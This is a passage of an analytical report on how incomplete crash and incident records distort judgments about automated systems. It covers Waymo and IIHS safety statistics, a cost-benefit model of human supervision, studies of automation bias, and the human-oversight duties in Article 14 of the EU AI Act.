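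Raw crash counts are even less useful. Most reports of crashes involving driver assistance concern Teslas, but *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) attributes this more to the size of Tesla's fleet than to a higher risk per mile.

### Two early studies with opposite answers

In 2015 Brandon Schoettle and Michael Sivak of the University of Michigan found that self-driving test cars had 9.1 crashes per million miles, compared with 1.9 for ordinary cars. A year later, Blanco and colleagues at Virginia Tech found that Google's self-driving cars crashed less often than cars driven by people. Both teams divided crashes by miles driven, but they counted different crashes.

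California required companies to report any crash that caused damage, however slight. The figure for ordinary cars came from crashes that the police knew about. Blanco and colleagues instead used Google's internal records and data from a study that had put cameras and sensors in the cars of about 3,500 volunteers. They could then compare crashes of similar severity, including human crashes that nobody had reported. (As Goodall notes, the Michigan samples were also so small that chance could explain the difference.)

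The cameras recorded many crashes that police files leave out. After adjusting for drivers' ages, Goodall gives a rate of about 26 crashes per million miles for the volunteers, of which fewer than 7 were serious enough to report to the police. A rate of 9.1 is much higher than 1.9 and much lower than 26, but either comparison is fair only if both rates count the same kinds of crash.

The Michigan baseline of 1.9 is also too low because it appears to count crashes rather than crashed vehicles. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each car has crashed after 100. A company's record gives the second rate, because it counts only the miles of its own cars. For the United States in 2022, Waymo gives 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles. That difference alone would make self-driving cars look about 1.7 times as bad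 as they were.

### Waymo's 271 million miles

Google's project became Waymo, a sister company that now runs driverless taxis. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares its crashes with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, whoever was at fault.

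| Outcome of crash | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

(The counts follow from Waymo's percentages and differences. The intervals allow for chance in Waymo's crashes and treat the human rate as exactly known.)

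The improvement varies by type of crash. Human drivers would have had about 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, while Waymo's cars had 15. Rear-end injury crashes fell only from 169 to 88, and they make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes.

Waymo takes its own crashes from its reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. The figures for human drivers come from police records and exclude freeways. Because crash rates differ between neighbourhoods, Waymo gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also assumes that 32% of human injury crashes are not reported to the police, and raises the human injury rate to account for them.

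Without this last step, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%, and the number of crashes avoided would fall from 841 to about 510. In September 2026, Waymo called its data "unequivocal" and announced that at least 841 people had avoided injury. The data strongly support a large reduction, but 841 is an estimate that depends on how many human crashes went unreported.

In June 2025, Waymo (2025) refocused its public page on the most severe outcomes. The change makes sense because crash records for human drivers are most complete for severe crashes. A company could use such a change to hide poor results, but Waymo still provides the figures for minor crashes as downloads.

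### An independent check

In the insurer-funded IIHS's *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) removed automated crashes that a person wouldn't have reported, instead of adding missing human crashes. They read companies' descriptions of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged that a reasonable person wouldn't have reported 78% of them to the police.

That left 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles, or 1.28 per million, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. The reduction is 68%, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%. For crashes with non-fatal injuries, it is 81%, with an interval of 68% to 89%. The results for smaller groups of crashes are much less certain. Waymo's rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% above the human rate, but Waymo had only three such crashes, and its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% below the human rate to nearly four times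 as high.

The two analyses disagree most about San Francisco:

| Injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's analysis | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| IIHS's analysis | 0.31 | 1.27 | 76% |

Waymo's estimate of the human crash rate is more than five times as high as IIHS's. IIHS averaged over the whole urban area and did not adjust for unreported crashes, and the two analyses cover different years. Giving more weight to dense streets seems right for a taxi service that operates there, but the company whose cars are being tested made that choice. Driverless cars have a lower crash rate than human drivers with either estimate, so the choice mainly affects the size of the benefit. For crashes of all severities in San Francisco, however, IIHS found a reduction of only 35%, which Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests may reflect inconsistencies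 in which crashes count as reportable.

Even IIHS had to rely on descriptions written by the companies. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to identify from such descriptions which vehicle had struck the other. The recorded points of contact showed that the automated car was the striking vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model identified it as such in only 7 of them. Human readers may be better at resisting the companies' framing, but they work from the same descriptions.

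Many driverless cars are also empty, so nobody inside can get hurt. Of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS sample, 31 had no occupants. In Jang's study of more serious crashes, which covered several companies' cars, 28% injured someone, compared with 66% of similar crashes with human drivers. The share was 44% for occupied driverless cars, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. Waymo's best answer is that airbags open in empty cars too, and crashes in which an airbag opened fell by the same 82% as injury crashes.

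Streetsblog USA argues that the average human driver may be too easy a standard, since the average includes people who are drunk or texting. Teoh and colleagues reply that it is legitimate to compare driverless cars both with how people actually drive and with how well they could drive. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study that the insurer Swiss Re carried out with Waymo, covering claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Injury claims were 92% less frequent than for all human drivers, and 90% less frequent than for people driving recent models, a somewhat harder test.

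None of this shows that driverless cars in general are safe. Waymo is the only company that publishes enough mileage for a comparison, and analysts cited by Quartz (2026) note that its cars keep to urban roads it has mapped in advance. Cruise, owned by General Motors, had 41 driverless crashes that IIHS thought people might have reported, but no usable mileage data. Uber and Cruise have both closed their programmes. Judging the technology by Waymo alone creates the same survivorship bias as judging investment funds only by those that still exist, and in this case the bias makes the machines look better.

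### Deaths and the rule of three

Deaths are so rare that a fleet must drive many miles without one before we can conclude that its death rate is low. If the chance of a death in any one mile is p, the chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% as p rises to about 3/n. After n miles without a death, we can be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

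In the United States, a recent rate was 1.26 deaths per 100 million miles. To show that it was no worse than human drivers at that rate, a self-driving fleet would need to drive about 240 million miles without a death. The rate has varied between about 1.1 and 1.4 since 2014, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving*, so the fleet might need from about 215 to 270 million miles.

The national rate is an imperfect comparison because it includes freeways and counts deaths, whereas a company's record counts its vehicles' involvement in fatal crashes. Teoh and colleagues found 4,895 human drivers in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles on non-freeway roads in the areas where Waymo operated. That is 2.2 per 100 million miles, which lowers the required mileage to about 136 million.

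Waymo has driven twice that distance, but not without a death. In January 2025 a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, one of them an empty Waymo, and killed a man in another car. The Waymo did nothing wrong, but it belongs in the count because the human figure also includes drivers whom somebody else hit. Waymo's total of three crashes with a serious injury or death suggests that at most three were fatal. (It leaves out any crash for which it couldn't obtain the police report.)

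The rule of three works only for zero events, but the same reasoning gives a limit for other numbers:

| Fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles | Observed rate per 100 million miles | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 2.9 |

Waymo's upper limit is below the human rate of 2.2 with one fatal crash and just above it with two. Waymo's observed rate is lower than the human rate in every row, so its cars are probably involved in fewer fatal crashes, but the evidence is much weaker than for injuries. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles to analyse deaths separately.

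Waymo has reported driving more than 4 million miles a week, or over 200 million a year. But the company keeps changing its software and moving into new cities, so its past record is weaker evidence of how its cars will perform.

### Individual crashes beside the miles

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. She had run into the road between stopped vehicles during the morning drop-off. Thubron reports in *NHTSA opens investigation into Waymo after robotaxi hits child near school* that the car braked from 17 to 6 miles per hour before it hit her. Waymo claims that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 miles per hour, but that estimate comes from a model the company chose to cite in its own defence.

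Waymo (2026) reported a total of more than 220 million miles by the end of March, up from 170.7 million at the end of December. Some of the increase came from including Atlanta for the first time, so its cars probably drove about 45 million miles in those three months. Over that distance, average human drivers in the same areas would have had about 15 crashes that injured a pedestrian, while Waymo's cars would have had about one at their long-run rate.

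Mileage helps show how often such crashes happen, but it doesn't make the investigation unnecessary, because a fleet with a low overall crash rate can still drive too fast past schools. Fox News' *Waymo under federal investigation after child struck* explains that NHTSA wanted to know whether the car had been cautious enough, given the children, crossing guard and double-parked vehicles nearby.

Eleven days earlier, in Austin, Texas, a Waymo car had illegally passed a school bus with its stop arms out. According to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026), federal investigators found that the car stopped and prompted a remote human assistant to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove on.

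Six vehicles passed the stopped school bus that morning, but the headline mentioned only the Waymo. To compare Waymo with human drivers, we would need to know how many stopped school buses each had encountered. But the Austin school district had reported several similar incidents since the start of the school year, which suggests a fault shared by Waymo's cars.

Other stories involve no failure by the machine. *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* (Metzger, 2026) covers a collision in which a human driver rear-ended a Waymo. The company said its car had been yielding to a pedestrian, and police cited the other driver for following too closely. A newspaper would probably not report the same collision between two ordinary cars. Someone counting headlines would add this one to the evidence against driverless cars, even though it includes the police finding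 that the Waymo was not at fault.

### What crash news does to opinion and regulation

Surveys by AAA, the American motorists' association, suggest that the crashes of early 2018 reduced public trust in self-driving cars. In late 2017, 63% of American drivers said they would be too afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car. By April 2018, after Herzberg's death and a fatal crash involving Autopilot, 73% said so. A ten-point rise in a few months is large, but two surveys can't show which crash mattered more or whether something else was responsible. Failures of driver assistance may also have affected opinions of driverless cars, as in the experiments on spillover described earlier.

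The head of the Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA), which represents state safety officials, now makes the same complaint as Musk. In GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, he says that people expect driverless cars to be flawless while accepting the deaths that human drivers cause. Smart Cities Dive quotes him warning against overreacting to "a single viral video". He has much better evidence than Musk had in 2018, at least for Waymo, but one video can still reveal a fault that the whole fleet shares.

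Local politicians may respond to incidents that injury statistics leave out. eWeek's *Waymo's Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows* reports that after Waymo cars killed animals in San Francisco, residents protested, and Jackie Fielder, a member of the city's governing board, urged California to let local people vote on whether driverless cars could operate there.

The most drastic response followed a crash in San Francisco in October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which dragged her. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits within weeks, and the company stopped driverless operations across the country. The state's motor vehicle department said Cruise had at first failed to show it the part of the video in which the car dragged her. Cruise disputed this, but if the department was right, it had good reason to distrust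 the company's other crash reports.

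## How does an incomplete record distort decisions about human supervision?

Requiring a person to watch the machine and step in when it goes wrong is a milder response to a failure than suspending a permit. Whether this helps depends on how often the machine fails, how often the person would notice, and how often they would interfere when the machine was right. Officials and managers seldom know these numbers, so they are likely to rely on the failures and rescues they have heard about.

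### When supervision pays

Suppose software approves large payments for a company, and a clerk could check each one. Let p be the software's failure rate and d the chance that the clerk catches a failure and stops the payment. If each uncaught failure costs L, her checks save the company an average of p·d·L per payment.

She also costs something. The software is right in a share 1 − p of cases, and in a fraction f of those she wrongly overrides it, at a cost of K each time. Watching costs m per payment in wages and delay, whether or not anything is wrong. So supervision pays when:

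p·d·L > (1 − p)·f·K + m

Suppose a fraudulent payment costs $100,000 (L), the clerk wrongly blocks 1 in 100 good payments (f), each wrongful block costs $1,000 (K), and each check costs $5 of her time (m). These figures are all invented.

| Failure rate (p) | Chance she catches a failure (d) | Benefit per payment | Cost per payment | Does supervision pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.5 | $5 | $15 | No |
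| 1 in 1,000 | 0.5 | $50 | $15 | Yes |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 | $10 | $15 | No |

If she catches half of the failures, she is worth employing once the software fails more than about once in 3,300 payments, but if she catches a tenth, that threshold rises to about once in 670.

Supervision can save money even when it leads to more wrong decisions. At a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, the software alone gets 0.1% of payments wrong, at an average cost of $100 per payment. With the clerk (at d = 0.5), just over 1% are wrong, nearly all of them good payments she blocked. But the average cost falls to about $65, including her time, because the errors she adds cost much less than the ones she prevents.

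### How gaps in the record change the answer

Each gap described in earlier sections affects a different term. These examples use the same company, with one term misjudged at a time:

| Gap in the record | True value | Believed value | True benefit and cost | Believed benefit and cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publicised failures, unseen successes | p = 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | $5 against $15 | $50 against $15 |
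| Hidden failures | p = 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | $50 against $15 | $5 against $15 |
| Celebrated rescues | d = 0.1 | 0.5 | $10 against $15 | $50 against $15 |
| Forgotten mistaken overrides | f = 0.05 | 0.01 | $50 against $55 | $50 against $15 |

(The last two rows assume a failure rate of 1 in 1,000.) The mistake reverses the decision in every row. Someone who hears about failures but not successes will hire a clerk who costs three times what she saves. The opposite happened with Horizon. The Post Office treated software errors as theft, so it saw little reason to check the software.

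Three of the four gaps lead to too much supervision, but that doesn't show there is too much overall. The fourth, hidden failures, could outweigh the other three for a system whose errors are hard to notice. Estimating d, the share of failures that supervisors catch, from incident reports alone would also give a figure that is too low, and close to zero. Those reports usually describe failures that got past whoever was watching, while many rescues leave no record.

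Bounds on the number of unreported failures can show whether the missing reports could change the decision. If p is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000, the clerk saves at most $5 per payment, so the company doesn't need a better estimate. If p is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, she saves between $5 and $50 per payment, and the company needs a better estimate before it can decide.

### Do people notice when a reliable machine fails?

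News and incident files contain little information about d, but researchers can measure it by giving people a machine designed to fail. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people fly a simulator for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored for malfunctions, and they had to notice any that it missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant, at a high or a low level, for some participants and switched between the two levels every ten minutes for others.

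After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were substantially worse at detecting its failures. But when monitoring was their only task, they detected failures very efficiently, regardless of how reliable the routine was. This suggests that d depends heavily on what else the supervisor has to do. A company can raise d by giving her no other work, but this also raises m.

Failures were far more frequent in the simulator than they are in many real jobs. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* reports that operators of systems that fail once in 10 million hours tend to underestimate the chance of an error. Someone who supervised such a system for 2,000 hours a year over 40 years would have less than a 1% chance of seeing it fail. The public may know the system mainly by its failures, but the supervisor's own experience is also an incomplete record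 because it usually includes none.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of earlier experiments, found automation bias in experts as well as beginners, and in teams as well as individuals, and concluded that neither training nor instructions could prevent it. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes an experiment in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Their accuracy was roughly 80%, but fell to between 20% and 45% when the suggestions were wrong. Experience reduced the effect but didn't remove it. These radiologists could do the task well but usually missed the wrong suggestions, so skill at a task is a poor guide to detecting a machine's errors.

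Better machines may also make people less careful. In Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, recruiters who worked with a low-quality AI learned to interact with it better and improved their performance, an effect that came mainly from the more experienced recruiters. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, recruiters with a higher-quality AI evaluated applications less carefully and did worse. If the failure rate p and the supervisor's chance of catching a failure d fall together, the benefit of supervision shrinks faster than the failure rate. For example, if a machine fails a tenth as often and its supervisor becomes half as likely to catch a failure, the benefit of supervision falls to a twentieth of what it was.

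### Watching AI agents

Recent studies of people who check AI systems' work have found similar weaknesses. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants oversaw an AI agent that wrote computer code. They ran tests and inspected the results, but they didn't produce the evidence that would have exposed a silent defect, one that caused no visible error. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success at finding defects varied a lot. A manager who judged them by how busy or confident they seemed would have overestimated how well they detected defects.

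*EduPanel* (2026) comes closest to measuring both d and f. Researchers planted errors in some of an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, then had experts review the ratings. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors, from 29% of the smaller ones to 55% of the largest, and disagreed with 10% of the correct ratings. If the clerk performed like this, her mistaken overrides would cost about $100 per payment, and she would be worth employing only if the software failed more than about once in 420 payments. But the experts rarely changed their own ratings, even when they recognised that the AI's were wrong. Under the rule, noticing a failure has no value unless the person acts on it, so the experts' effective d, and probably their f, was lower than these figures.

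Faster supervision isn't necessarily more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new display that spelled out a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate.

Another way to save time is to send people only the cases on which the machine is unsure. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 such questions, 76 of which the AI had answered incorrectly. Seeing the AI's suggestions improved people's accuracy on the questions it had answered correctly. It did not meaningfully improve their accuracy on the others, where they adopted the AI's wrong answers more than half the time. People could well do better on such cases if they answered before seeing the suggestion, though that would take more time.

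The amount of human review an automated system needs is hard to predict from its accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability target, one needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%.

### Are people and AI better together?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviewed 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 that measured how well people and AI performed alone and together. In more than 95% of the combinations, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, a common form of human supervision.

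The combinations did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations on average. But they did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39). The result depended on who was stronger:

| | Combination compared with the better of the two |
|---|---|
| The person was better alone | 0.46 standard deviations better |
| The AI was better alone | 0.54 standard deviations worse |

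One set of experiments shows both results. An AI was 73% accurate at spotting fake hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate, and together they reached 69%. For identifying birds, the AI was again 73% accurate, people were 81% accurate, and together they reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to distrust the AI. In terms of the rule, they have a high d and a low f.

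Results varied widely around the average, and the loss may depend on the period. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the studies from 2022 and 2023 alone showed no overall effect in either direction. But Vaccaro and colleagues repeated the review for generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, in *AutoAnalysis* (2026). Its 420 papers hardly overlapped with the first set. Combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, and again did worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.35. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, and the authors checked only 30 papers at each stage, so individual figures may be wrong. The review also found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although this could reflect other differences between the studies.

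Of the second review's 1,955 results, only 171 included a measurement of the AI working alone. The other 91% can show that a person does better with the AI's help, but not whether the AI would have done better without the person. The typical paper would therefore give readers a flattering impression of human involvement even if all its results were correct.

These averages aren't enough to decide whether to supervise a particular system, because an AI that is wrong about a quarter of hotel reviews is very different from one that fails once in 10,000 decisions. Most accuracy measures also count all errors equally, so blocking a good payment would lower the clerk's score as much as stopping a fraud would raise it.

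### Officials and managers who override

Estimating f from real workplaces is difficult for the same reason that a loan officer can't learn whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. American bail judges, for example, decide whether to release defendants before trial, often with a recommendation from an algorithm. If a judge detains someone whom the algorithm would have released, nobody finds out how that person would have behaved.

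Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, developed statistical methods to deal with this gap and applied them to judges in one American city. When they overrode the algorithm, 90% of the judges did worse than it would have done, and most did no better than if they had chosen at random which recommendations to reject. The remaining 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness, a difference that an average across all judges would hide. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in courts, suggests that these judges may be better at picking out useful information that the algorithm lacks, but notes that the evidence comes from only 62 judges.

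Managers seem to have similar trouble. Hoffman, Kahn and Li, in *Discretion in Hiring*, followed 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. Managers who appeared to hire against the test's recommendations hired worse employees on average. In an experiment on detecting lies, *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) found that people guided by a model with 90% accuracy were right only 76% of the time. Even if they caught none of the model's mistakes, they must have reversed at least 16% of its correct judgements, which is 16 times the value of f in the payments example.

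The best counter-example comes from a child-abuse hotline where staff used a risk score to help decide which calls to investigate. A glitch made the tool display some wrong scores. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova found that staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores, presumably because they had other information about the family. Staff decisions agreed with the tool's scores more often after it was introduced than before, so staff had not simply ignored it.

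Judges may also accept or reject advice for reasons other than its accuracy. Albright compared bail cases with and without recommendations and found that lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. This fits the idea that judges expect less blame for a mistaken decision if an algorithm recommended it. Mistaken overrides can also affect some groups more than others. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) describes evidence from Kentucky that judges were more likely to override a low-risk score when the defendant was Black.

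However, people don't always change their decisions in response to an algorithm. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites a randomised trial in which giving judges a risk score had little overall effect on their decisions or on how defendants later behaved. Together, the studies suggest that mistaken overrides are common enough to matter, and that f varies too much between people and jobs to apply a value from one workplace to another.

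### Separating failure from harm

In February 2026, Srivastava and Sah proposed a framework that treats the chance of a failure and the chance that it causes harm as separate problems:

expected loss = P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H]

P(F) is the chance that the system fails. P(H | F, A) is the chance that a failure leads to harm at automation level A, which runs from 0 to 1. E[S | H] is the average severity of the harm. These three terms correspond roughly to p, 1 − d and L in the rule above.

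The middle term is the framework's main contribution. If a wrong output does harm if and only if somebody or something carries it out, P(H | F, A) is the chance that it gets carried out. Without improving the software, a company can lower that chance by requiring approval, making the system easier to stop or detecting failures sooner. Srivastava and Sah rate a system's automation on these three features and take the worst score, since one weak point can be enough for a failure to cause harm.

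The main example is Knight Capital, an American trading firm. On 1 August 2012 it installed software that reactivated old code by mistake, and it lost $440 million in 45 minutes before staff stopped the software. The firm's orders went out automatically, so a human check on unusual orders might have limited the losses.

But their calculation from this case contains the selection error this report describes. They treat the $440 million loss as an average, assume a 90% chance that a failure causes harm and a maximum exposure of $500 million, and conclude that each installation had about a 98% chance of failing. They chose this installation because it had failed. To estimate the chance of failure, they would need to know how many similar installations had gone smoothly.

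In a second, invented example, a lender receives 1,000 loan applications a month. Its software fails on 3% of them, and each failure that causes harm costs $50,000. With little supervision, 85% of failures cause harm, and the lender loses $1,275,000 a month. With human review, 15% cause harm, and it loses $225,000. If the reviewers cost $100,000 a month, the lender saves a net $950,000.

This result depends on reviewers catching 85% of failures, which Srivastava and Sah assume without evidence. If reviewers caught 44%, as the *EduPanel* experts did, the lender would still gain $335,000. If they caught less than about 22%, review would cost more than it saved. The framework also has no term for mistaken overrides, because it assumes that harm occurs only when the machine fails. If reviewers wrongly rejected 10% of the correct decisions and each mistake cost $1,000, the lender would lose another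 $97,000 a month.

Srivastava and Sah leave testing the framework to later research. They suggest that incident reports should record how automated the system was when it failed, and that companies should log failures caught before they did harm. Such logs would include the rescues that most estimates of d leave out.

### When the possible loss is enormous

Attending to rare failures can be reasonable even for someone who knows exactly how rare they have been. Suppose a failure would cost $1 billion instead of $100,000, and everything else in the payments example stays the same. With d at 0.5, supervision would pay for itself if the machine failed more than once in about 33 million decisions.

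By the rule of three, a machine would need to make about 100 million decisions without a failure before anyone could be 95% sure that its failure rate was below 3 in 100 million. No ordinary record is that long. Even then, the evidence would apply only to similar conditions. A new version of the software, a new city or a political crisis could make the old record unreliable. People may learn more about such dangers from one dramatic failure than from a long list of successes, because the failure shows that a certain kind of failure is possible.

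The argument is stronger if the loss is irreversible. A company that supervises a payment system too little can discover its mistake, pay for the damage and hire a clerk, but nobody could adjust the policy after a nuclear war. In Srivastava and Sah's model, the recommended level of automation also falls as severity rises, other things being equal.

All of this depends on d, the person's chance of catching the catastrophic failure. Suppose the billion-dollar failure has a chance of 1 in a million per decision. A person with an even chance of catching it saves an average of $500 per decision, but one with a 1 in 100 chance saves only $10, which doesn't cover her $15 cost. If she can't catch it at all, she adds no protection, however large the loss L is. Her chance of catching it may be quite different from her record on everyday failures, because she may have only minutes to act, as Petrov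 did, or may never have practiced. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people lose the ability to engage with systems that don't need regular intervention, although they must still be ready to step in at critical moments.

High stakes can also raise K, the harm done by a mistaken override. At Three Mile Island, operators turned a minor incident into a disaster by overriding a working safety system. If a mistaken override does as much harm as a failure, then K equals L and, leaving aside the cost of watching, the rule becomes p·d > (1 − p)·f. If a machine fails once in 33 million decisions and a person catches half of its failures, supervision meets this rule only if she makes no more than one mistaken override in about 67 million decisions, and nobody is that reliable.

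Human supervision works best when the supervisor's power does little damage if used wrongly. Pausing a payment or delaying a missile launch, unlike cutting off a reactor's emergency cooling, can do little harm compared with the failure it might prevent. Where no low-risk pause is available, a second sensor or a limit on what the machine can do may offer more protection than a supervisor.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

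The EU has made human supervision a legal duty for high-risk AI systems. Under Article 14 of the AI Act, as set out in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures must be in proportion to the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. The people in charge must be able to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and watch for anomalies
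- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override what it decided
- stop it, so that it comes to a halt in a safe state.

When a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other physical features, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for policing and border control. If each had an independent 50% chance of catching a false match, together they would catch 75% of false matches. But both may trust the machine too much, so the real gain from a second check is probably smaller.

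According to an annotated copy, Article 14 takes effect on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI covered by the product laws in Annex I.

Several of these duties could raise d, and halting in a safe state keeps K low. But the article mentions only automation bias, not algorithm aversion, so it warns people about accepting wrong outputs without an equivalent warning about rejecting correct ones. Even that warning may achieve little if the 2010 review is right that instructions can't prevent automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) observe in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act requires providers to enable awareness of the bias, and they describe the division of responsibility between those who build a system and those who use it as asymmetric.

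In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2021) of the University of Michigan surveyed 41 such policies and argued that people can't do the oversight they require. The policies then create a false sense of security, because an agency can adopt a faulty algorithm on the grounds that somebody will check it. They also let agencies and vendors shift the blame for the algorithm's errors to the person overseeing it. In Hindi (2025), *Green: Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?*, Green adds that overseers often have many cases to review on a tight schedule.

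Green would put the burden on institutions instead. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the proposed supervision works. The public would review that case before the algorithm went into use. In the rule's terms, the agency would have to measure d before relying on it.

The case for Article 14 rests on more than the number of errors people catch. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) notes that people may regard a human decision as more legitimate, and that a judge needs the power to override when the data are wrong or the case is unusual. A person can also listen to whoever the decision affects. In *Discretion in the Loop*, college advisers learned information from students that the algorithm didn't have, and used it to choose better help. A rule that counts only prevented losses leaves out these benefits.

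Supervision can also improve the record. If reviewers had compared a sample of the shortfalls Horizon reported with outside evidence, they would have learned something about p, even if they had been too slow to prevent the losses in those cases. This supports checking a sample carefully more than it supports looking hurriedly at every decision.

Green's objection is strongest against a rule that only requires a person to be present. Article 14 also requires that people be able to oversee the system "effectively", but it doesn't specify what share of failures they must catch or require anyone to test them. A company could test its reviewers by planting known errors among real cases, as in *EduPanel*, and counting both the errors they missed and the correct outputs they rejected.
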